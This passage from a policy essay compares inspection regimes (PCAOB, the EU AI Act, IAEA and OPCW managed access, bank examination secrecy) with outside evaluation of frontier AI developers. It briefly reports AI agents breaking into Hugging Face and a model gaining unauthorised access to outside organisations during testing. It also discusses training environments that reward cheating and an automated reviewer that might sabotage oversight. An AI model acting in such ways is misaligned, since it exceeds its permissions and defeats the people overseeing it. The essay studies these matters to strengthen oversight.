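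The threat to the companies' listings seems to have secured access that years of negotiation had not, though that access may have depended partly on some companies leaving. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. If they held the most sensitive papers, their departure made it easier for China to open the remaining files.

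The United States can still respond under the Act if access fails again. The PCAOB can make a new determination whenever Chinese authorities obstruct it, without waiting for its next yearly review, and this would start the waiting period for a trading ban. Congress shortened that period from three years to two in late December 2022.

### The European Commission's powers over AI

The EU relies on the same kind of leverage over American AI developers, which want to sell in Europe. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that its AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

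The Commission normally begins by requesting documents. Under *Article 91*, it may request the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most advanced models. It may appoint outside experts to do the work.

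Under the Act, evaluators get roughly "access through APIs or source code", which could mean very little in practice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines this access in more detail than most AI contracts do. The European Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may ask for everything that employees can reach, and more. It can set minimum connection speeds, which matter to a tester who needs thousands of answers to find a rare one. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, since the developer could otherwise learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

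If an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission may request safeguards. Under *Article 93*, where "necessary and appropriate", it may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing information, giving misleading information and refusing access to a model are each enough for a fine, even if the model turns out to be harmless. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

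Like the FDA's rule, this punishes the refusal itself, but the European penalty takes much longer to impose. The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Meanwhile, the developer can normally keep selling the model. In an emergency the Commission may block sales sooner, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. A refusal might count as an infringement, but it would not by itself show that the risk exists.

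None of these four articles lets officials enter a developer's offices. The Commission has that power under some other laws. In December 2025, for example, it inspected the online retailer Temu in Ireland without warning, under rules on foreign subsidies. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to hand over some of the information and records requested.

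### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions. More than thirty companies received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

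Two incidents from the summer soon took up much of the attention. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. In November the Commission asked for more. Its questions included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

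The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg. On the record, a Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In September, another spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

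Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI has disclosed that a research model it used only internally played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models like this may fall under the Act even though the public never uses them. The Commission also won't have full powers over models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

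The Commission may also lack the people to use its powers. Even if it can demand a model's weights, for example, it needs staff with the expertise to examine them. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The evaluator who can only complain or leave

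An evaluator working under a contract has none of these powers. Even a government body can lack them if it depends on the developer's agreement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, the company committed to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena thinks Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects to relying on good faith for work that regulators should be doing.

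An AI evaluator that is refused access can resign or, if its contract allows, tell the public. In accounting, a resignation itself becomes public. When an auditor resigns from an American listed company, the company must announce it within four business days and describe certain recent disagreements, including any over the scope of the audit. The company must also ask the auditor for a letter saying whether its account is right. Investors read these filings as a warning. An AI evaluator bound by a confidentiality clause may leave without anyone outside the company knowing it was there. Developers and evaluators could write similar disclosure requirements into their contracts without waiting for a new law.

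In Europe, evaluators may also be able to use the European Commission's powers. If the Commission appoints an evaluator as an independent expert, the evaluator can test a model on the Commission's terms, and the developer risks a fine if it refuses. But when the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. However, the evaluators who know frontier models best mostly learned about them by working under such contracts, so the Commission may have to choose between evaluators with more experience and those with fewer ties to the industry.

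## How can an inspector check something secret without learning the secret?

A company or government that turns an inspector away may be protecting a legitimate secret. The owner of a uranium enrichment plant has to keep its centrifuge designs from competitors and from countries that want a bomb, and an inspector who studied the machines closely could pass what they learned to either. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have worked around such secrets for decades, mostly by asking narrow questions that they can answer with evidence that reveals little else.

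### Measuring what goes in and out

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material. Most have signed an agreement based on INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements.

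Inspectors can calculate how much uranium is unaccounted for without knowing how a plant's machines work. Suppose one area of a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. According to the books, 510 kg should remain. If a physical count finds 508 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. The agency reports that figure with its margin of error, because small measurement errors add up in a large plant.

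The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* protects the plant's owner in several other ways. On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points", where they can measure or watch the flow of material. They may also read the plant's accounting and operating records. The state can ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself. Inspectors can examine a particularly sensitive design on the premises without taking a copy, as long as the design stays available for them to examine again.

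The state also approves each inspector. The agency proposes a name, and the state has thirty days to answer and can withdraw its approval later. Repeated refusals can go to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents its member states. A state can keep out someone it suspects of spying, but it can also remove the people who know its plants best. In September 2023 Iran barred several inspectors who, according to the agency, made up about a third of its most experienced core group for the country.

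### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had a safeguards agreement and passed its inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to those the inspectors visited. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Before the war, they had learned little about undeclared work by accounting for the material Iraq declared.

The IAEA could introduce some remedies under its existing agreements, such as satellite imagery and environmental sampling, but it needed new legal authority to see all parts of a country's nuclear industry, from mines to waste. In 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which a country can accept in addition to its safeguards agreement.

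The protocol introduced complementary access, which lets inspectors go beyond the strategic points to look for undeclared material or resolve an inconsistency in the state's declaration. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells American companies that these visits are "not routine". The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors who are already at a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

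When inspectors gained wider access, states wanted more protection for their secrets. Article 7 of the protocol lets a state ask for managed access, an inspection arranged so that the inspector can settle the question asked without seeing unrelated secrets. A state can request it for three reasons: to stop the spread of information that would help someone build a bomb, to meet safety or physical security requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. The arrangements must still let the agency do what it must to give "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

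*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how governments argued over that list. Germany wanted it to include classified information. The Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted, and the committee left the word out. The committee also left out "national security", which Australia had suggested but later considered too open to interpretation.

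The negotiators split the remaining decisions between the two sides. For example, the state decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, and the agency decides which activities it needs to carry out. Greece proposed writing the agency's power to decide this into the text, but the chairman thought it unnecessary because everyone already understood it. That may have been a mistake, since a state can dispute an unwritten understanding more easily than a sentence in a treaty.

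Germany also questioned whether anyone could ever establish that something was absent. The agency's staff replied that this should be possible at a specific location, but they did not claim to do it for a whole country. Rosenthal and colleagues note that by the end of 2007, 82 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. The agency had concluded that all nuclear material in 47 of them remained in peaceful use. It was still looking for undeclared activities in the other 35, and said only that their declared material was accounted for.

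### Managed access at an American company

*Complementary Access* (2008), a set of US regulations, describes how such a visit works at a private business. If the company does not consent within four hours, the Bureau of Industry and Security seeks a warrant. A Host Team of US officials stays with the international inspectors throughout. The team can clear papers from offices and cover equipment, and the inspectors may not remove a document, photograph or sample without the team's consent. If these measures stop the inspectors from achieving their aims, the team must make every reasonable effort to find another way.

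The records that are off limits are much the same kinds as in an FDA inspection, but the leader of the Host Team can allow access to any of them after deciding that it is appropriate and necessary for the visit. The regulations also keep employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies off the Host Team, presumably so that companies don't have to worry that a nuclear visit will lead to a fine for something else.

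The United States, which already has nuclear weapons, accepted the protocol voluntarily and excludes activities of direct national security significance from it altogether. These visits are therefore a poor test of whether managed access can protect a military secret.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any facility on the other's territory, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The host has no right to refuse. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also routinely visits declared sites.

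Suppose one government suspects another of making nerve agent in a workshop on a missile base. It sends the OPCW a map of the site with a proposed boundary and explains its concern. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, then sets the timetable for inspecting the undeclared site.

| Time from the team's arrival in the country | What happens |
|---|---|
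| At least 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| By hour 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the proposed boundary or offers a wider one that contains it |
| By hour 36 | The host brings the team to the boundary, where inspectors can watch the exits and take air and soil samples |
| Up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site | The two sides negotiate if they still disagree about the boundary, and the host's version stands if they fail to agree |
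| By hour 108 | The host must give access inside the boundary that the accuser proposed |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The team must finish, unless the host agrees to an extension |

The host could therefore have five days between learning the location and letting the team in, or longer if it got more than the minimum notice. The inspectors can check departing trucks, but not people or their private cars. Access to a declared site is much faster. The team must reach the boundary within 24 hours of arriving, and at most kinds of declared site the briefing and planning that follow may take no more than three hours.

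Once the team is inside, it negotiates with the host over what to see and how. The host may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons by:

- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- logging off computers and switching off data displays;
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
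- having inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random;
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into part of the site.

At the missile base, the host might cover the missiles and let the inspectors choose 10 of the 40 workshops at random to inspect. If only one workshop contains evidence of nerve agent, the inspectors have a 25% chance of choosing it. If four do, they have a 70% chance of choosing at least one. Random selection is therefore much better at detecting an activity spread over several workshops than one confined to a single workshop.

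The host must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it covers or closes off has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they got and how far this allowed them to do their job, much as an auditor reports a scope limitation.

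### Why nobody has requested one

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Yet Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no country had used it by June 2026.

The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, which would help explain why nobody has requested one, but it did not deter Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Other members responded with fact-finding missions and investigations, but none requested a challenge inspection.

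The risks to the accuser probably explain more. A government has to submit the information behind its concern, which could expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. If the host uses the five days to clean up, the inspectors may find nothing, and the host can then claim it was cleared. The host could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's sites. And because nobody has ever made a request, the first one would seem especially hostile. AI inspections that require a formal accusation might go unused for similar reasons.

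### An instrument that answers yes or no

A host can limit the analysis of a sample so that the inspector learns only whether a banned chemical is present. Arms control researchers have applied the same idea to nuclear warheads. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle 100 warheads and presents 100 sealed containers. Inspectors could check the contents by measuring their radiation, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the warheads' design.

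An information barrier is a system that takes the measurement, analyses it inside closed electronics and shows only the answer. In one common design, the instrument uses gamma rays to determine whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and neutrons to estimate whether the amount exceeds an agreed minimum. If the object passes both tests, a green light comes on. The minimum can be set well below the true amount, so the green light does not reveal how much plutonium a warhead contains.

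Each side has reason to distrust an instrument supplied by the other. The host fears that it will store or leak the data, and the inspector fears that it will show a green light whatever it measures. British and Norwegian researchers began work in 2007 on a barrier that both sides could design together. One safeguard is to build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the copy that measured the warhead because it may hold secret data, so the inspector never gets to examine that copy.

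In 2014 researchers at Princeton proposed a way to avoid storing the secret in electronics. The host secretly loads a set of neutron detectors with counts that are the reverse of those a real warhead would produce, high where the warhead would give few neutrons and low where it would give many. If the object in the container matches the real warhead, the two patterns add up to a uniform total that reveals nothing; otherwise the total is uneven. The host prepares two sets, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the container and which to use on a warhead already known to be real, so a host that tampered with one set would risk exposure. Inspectors still need a genuine warhead to compare against, which they might get by choosing one from a deployed missile. No treaty has yet used either method to confirm that a warhead is real.

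### North Korea and Iran

These techniques assume that the host wants to show it has kept the rules. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples that inspectors took at the sites they were allowed to visit suggested it had done so several times, so the accounting had worked.

In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two other sites that it thought held waste from the undeclared work. Its standard agreement lets it seek this kind of access beyond the usual places, but the state has to agree. If the state doesn't, the Board can call for urgent action and eventually report the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military. The Board insisted on access, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the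 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported the country to the Security Council in April, but the inspectors did not get access. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Managed access would probably not have settled the dispute, because the waste that inspectors needed to examine was also what North Korea wanted to keep secret.

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and in July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. The remaining inspectors left the country. Some returned in August, and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards fuller access. Iran declared that agreement void in November, after the agency's Board demanded information about its uranium and the bombed sites.

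The agency estimated that before the attacks Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. It has not been able to verify what happened to the material. In January 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had visited the declared facilities that were not bombed, but none of the three main sites that were hit.

Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to make the attacks possible, and argued that the bombed sites were unsafe to visit. Iran may also have been hiding how much of its uranium survived. Covering equipment would not solve either problem. The inspectors mainly want to know where the uranium is, and Iran has reason to fear that revealing its location would help someone bomb it.

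### The equivalents at an AI developer

A frontier developer's secrets include its model weights, its training methods and its customers' data. Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to see more of these secrets than remote evaluators would, sometimes by accident. They suggest that developers supervise evaluators, keep them physically apart from unrelated work and limit what they take away.

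Developers and evaluators could copy the split in Article 7 without any new technology. A contract that lets a developer withhold any "confidential information" has the same weakness that the Netherlands saw in the word "classified". A better contract would list the permitted reasons for withholding information, let the evaluator decide which checks its conclusion requires, and require the developer to offer another way to answer the evaluator's question when it withholds something. For example, a developer that won't show the evaluator a safety monitor's code could let the evaluator run test cases through the live monitor.

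**Secured rooms.** Evaluators could work on the company's computers in a room where personal devices are banned, and the company could check their notes before they leave. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way when they study a design on the premises. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes similar rooms to keep AI researchers from secretly doing work banned under an international agreement.

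When evaluators work on the company's computer, the company has to trust them not to pass on secrets they remember. The evaluators have to trust that the computer is showing them the real system and complete logs, which they can partly test by triggering an event and checking that it appears in the logs. They may also want the company to stop logging their searches, as the European Commission can require.

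**Sampling training environments.** A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises and earns rewards. If a badly designed environment rewards cheating, the model may learn to cheat. Charnock and colleagues include these environments among the systems evaluators could examine, but a developer may not want to reveal all of them.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 training environments and lets evaluators choose 200 at random. If 30 of the 2,000 reward cheating, the evaluators have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 10%. Evaluators also have to trust that the list is complete and that nobody changes an environment after it is chosen. The developer can address the worry about changes by giving evaluators a digital fingerprint of every environment beforehand, since any later change to a file would change its fingerprint. To test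 whether the list is complete, evaluators would need other evidence, such as records of how much computing power was used in training.

**Automated review.** Scher suggests having an AI system read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only whether they break a rule. This is the closest equivalent to an information barrier, and it could cover far more material than human inspectors could read. Scher notes that inspectors would need to know that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewing system is competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the process.

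An automated code reviewer requires more trust than a warhead detector, because the detector measures a few physical properties, whereas the reviewer has to judge what a program is for. Evaluators could test the reviewer by planting known violations among the files. They should also keep the developer from practising on an identical copy, because the developer could rewrite forbidden code until the copy approved it.

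Measurements taken outside the computers would reveal less. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Like weighing uranium, this can show that an activity is taking place without revealing how it works. But the result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer that disguises its work.

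Ansari also finds that tools for verifying AI work while keeping its details private are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. Ansari recommends holding such hardware to a standard like the IAEA's, under which tampering leaves evidence even if the equipment cannot prevent it. The IAEA's seals, for example, don't prevent anyone from opening a container, but they show inspectors if someone has.

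None of these methods covers a computer that inspectors don't know about, which was also the problem in Iraq. Scher cites an estimate that developing about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the computing power of fewer than eight high-end chips. A hidden group with so little equipment would be very hard to find by measuring electricity, so Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to detect secret projects.

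## Who keeps the secrets that inspectors learn, and what does secrecy cost?

Managed access hides some secrets from inspectors, but most inspectors still learn things that could badly hurt a company. A bank that tells an examiner it may run short of cash next month could lose its depositors if the news got out. Under many access regimes, companies therefore show inspectors more because the law punishes inspectors who pass it on. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the inspector to act on what it learned.

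### Who owns a bank's examination report

American bank regulators call what they learn or write when examining a bank confidential supervisory information. It includes examination reports, letters listing problems, and the bank's rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, this information belongs to the Federal Reserve, even when the copy is in the bank's files. The bank may show it to its directors and staff and, on certain conditions, to its outside lawyers and auditors. The bank needs permission to show it to anyone else, including a company that wants to buy the bank. It therefore can't advertise a top rating or say publicly that it thinks its examiner is wrong.

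The rules don't cover records that the bank made for its own business. Suppose an examiner writes that a bank would run out of cash in a crisis. Securities law may require a listed bank to tell investors about the shortage, but the bank is not allowed to tell them that the examiner raised it. Investors get management's description of the problem, which will probably be milder than the examiner's.

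People who sue a bank often want its examination reports as evidence. The regulator can object by claiming the bank examination privilege, which the bank cannot waive because it belongs to the regulator. A federal appeals court explained in 1992 that the privilege exists because supervision depends on continuous and fairly informal conversation, in which bankers have to be forthcoming and examiners frank. The privilege protects an examiner's opinions and recommendations but not facts, and a judge can override it if the other side's need is strong enough. In the *Bankers Trust* case of 1995, another appeals court held that the Federal Reserve could not use its own rules to make a bank defy a court's order to produce documents.

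Banks also get protection for their lawyers' advice. A company that shows such advice to an outsider usually loses the right to keep it out of court, and most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. Congress made an exception for bank regulators in 2006, so a bank can give its regulator a lawyer's report on a fraud and the report stays privileged against everyone else.

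### What the FDA publishes

Drug inspectors have strict duties of secrecy too. Section 331(j) of Title 21 of the US Code makes it a crime to reveal a trade secret learned in an inspection, except within the responsible department or in court cases under the same law. Section 1905 of Title 18 covers a wider range of business information. A federal employee who discloses it without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job.

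The FDA publishes much more than bank regulators do. When inspectors see problems at a factory, they leave its managers a list of them, called a Form 483. The FDA puts many of these lists online after blacking out trade secrets, and it also publishes its warning letters. This is partly because of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The act exempts bank examination reports as a class, but for a drug factory the FDA mostly has to identify the particular passages to withhold because they reveal confidential business information.

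Redaction can still remove the information a reader most needs. A published list may show that a factory's staff ignored failed tests, but not which medicine they were testing. The news organisation ProPublica complained in 2025 that the FDA was blacking out drug names, leaving patients unable to tell whether a bad report concerned their own pills.

In July 2025 the FDA also published more than 200 letters in which it had declined to approve a drug, and in September it promised to release new ones promptly. Companies had previously described these letters to investors in their own words. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 such letters with the companies' press releases. The releases included only 14% of the agency's statements about what was wrong. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching releases mentioned this.

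### Inspectors who change jobs

An inspector who takes a job in the industry still knows the secrets learned during inspections, and may have gone easy on a future employer. Section 1820(k) of Title 12 therefore imposes a cooling-off period on senior bank examiners. Anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency may not accept pay from that bank or its parent company as an employee, director or consultant for a year after leaving. Violators can be banned from the industry for up to five years or fined up to $250,000.

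The rule is narrow. It doesn't stop the examiner from joining a competitor, which might benefit from the bank's secrets, or stop a determined person from leaking them. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired a former examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He was soon helping to advise a bank he had examined and using confidential supervisory documents, some of which a former colleague had sent him. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and Goldman paid about $86 million in penalties to New York State and the Federal Reserve.

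Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators could observe a cooling-off period before joining a developer they had assessed or one of its competitors. This restriction is broader than the bank rule. They acknowledge that it would make evaluators harder to recruit. Few people have the expertise, and most of the jobs that use it are at the developers, so a long ban might keep out many of the best candidates.

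### Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had criticised its plans for a cash shortage in 2021 and lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022. None of this was public. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more on the morning it closed. Around 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

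The Federal Reserve published the findings that April, along with a review that criticised its own supervisors for acting too slowly. Until then, secrecy had protected the supervisors as well as the bank, because nobody outside could ask why so many findings were still open. If large depositors had known about the findings in 2022, some might have moved their money gradually, and shareholders might have pressed the managers to fix the problems.

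They might also have caused the run a year earlier, because a list of 31 official criticisms is alarming even to a reader who doesn't know how many is normal. Outsiders had already missed a plainer warning in the bank's published accounts, which showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity of $16 billion.

There is some evidence that banks can survive bad publicity. Since about 1990, federal regulators have had to publish formal enforcement orders against banks. *Do Depositors Care about Enforcement Actions?* (Gilbert and Vaughan, 2001) found no unusual withdrawals after the Federal Reserve announced such orders in the 1990s. In May 2009 regulators published stress test results for 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. No runs followed, but the government had promised to supply any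 capital the banks couldn't raise. Neither case is much like that of Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly uninsured, talked to each other constantly and could move millions from a phone.

The other objection is that publicity would make bankers less candid with examiners. This is harder to test, because nobody records what bankers choose not to mention. The objection seems most convincing for early, tentative worries, and weaker for a problem that examiners have written down and the bank has acknowledged but not fixed a year later.

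Congress chose a compromise along these lines for audit firms. When the PCAOB criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism secret for twelve months and publishes it only if the firm has failed to fix the problem. Bank regulators have nothing similar. In October 2025 two of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to reserve formal findings for more serious financial problems, which would change how many findings examiners write without changing who can read them.

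### An AI evaluator's promise of silence

A private evaluator's duty of confidentiality comes from its contract with the developer. Evaluators take this duty seriously. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. But a contract binds only those who sign it. If someone harmed by an AI system sued the developer and demanded the evaluator's notes, the evaluator's promise of secrecy would not entitle it to refuse.

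Courts have been unwilling to give private inspectors a privilege of their own. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authorities wanted papers in which an auditor had estimated how much extra tax its client might owe. The Supreme Court ordered the auditor to hand them over, reasoning that an auditor is a "public watchdog" whose first loyalty is to investors. The Court was not very worried that companies would stop confiding in auditors, because an auditor who can't get the facts can't give a clean opinion. AI evaluators don't have that leverage over developers, so the worry is more serious for them.

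The risk of compelled disclosure already affects what developers might share. Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to it once an evaluator has them. They recommend that contracts require evaluators to warn the developer of a legal demand, where the law allows, and to seek a court order limiting who sees the material. They also recommend preserving evaluators' whistleblower rights. These terms are sensible, but a judge doesn't have to follow them. A developer that gave an evaluator its lawyers' report on an incident would also risk losing privilege over it, whereas a bank could give such a report to the Federal Reserve without losing privilege. A legislature could extend the 2006 exception to accredited evaluators, but it would then need to decide who gets accredited.

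### The redactions in METR's November 2026 assessment

The most important test so far of an AI evaluator's secrecy terms is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evidence included training metrics, computing power figures, benchmark scores for internal models and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

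Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work. METR had the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

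Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under worse terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication. Anthropic still redacted nothing, but the review was based solely on the company's internal risk report, so the reviewers had far fewer secrets to give away. Deeper access makes an evaluator's conclusion better informed, but it can also mean that the evaluator publishes a smaller share of the reasons for it.

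Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a bad trade for AI at present. Investors can rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers because accountants have settled methods. AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so their verdicts depend heavily on judgment that other researchers need to examine. For example, much of the METR evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

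Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If its methods for speeding up research became public, other developers could copy them, which should worry anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which reason led to a given redaction.

### Who could check a redaction?

Readers currently depend on evaluators such as METR, which has often seen material that a developer withholds from the public. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version. In a later case, the two versions differed in tone. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that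 the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

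However, an evaluator is not an ideal judge of redactions to its own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, describes METR's decisions about which redactions mattered as "a subjective judgment call". METR also says that it relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the process. For example, it let them leave the pilot silently.

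On 27 November 2026 the House of Commons committee that covers business and science requested the unredacted report so that it could see the missing evidence of acceleration. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that secret information can be shown to Parliament without being published.

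Anthropic has grounds for caution. In 2018 another Commons committee compelled an American businessman visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and then published many of them. The US Congress has stronger powers to obtain documents, and Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. The law that forbids FDA inspectors to reveal trade secrets explicitly does not authorise withholding them from Congress. But a legislative committee has few staff who could interpret training metrics, and its members have political reasons to reveal what they learn.

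American courts handle a similar problem under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency that withholds records usually has to give the court an itemised list with a reason for each omission, and the judge can read the originals in private. METR's table resembles the itemised list. A contract could add the private review by naming an arbitrator, with a technical adviser, to read the disputed passages and restore any that the company had no good reason to remove.

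A public body like the PCAOB could do this more regularly. The PCAOB's inspectors read the private files behind an auditor's opinion, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects what they collect from use in civil lawsuits. An equivalent for AI could read the full version of METR's assessment and tell the public whether the evidence supports its conclusion. It could also set an expiry date for each redaction. Twelve months might be enough for many training methods, which go out of date quickly, while instructions for defeating a safeguard might need to stay secret for as long as anyone uses the model.

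## Should inspectors work inside the company all the time?

Most external inspectors visit only briefly, but two kinds of American regulator assign staff to individual companies all year round. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and bank regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the bank teams as a precedent when he promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let evaluators work inside the company. Both arrangements have existed for decades, and each has had a serious failure while its inspectors were on site.

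### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

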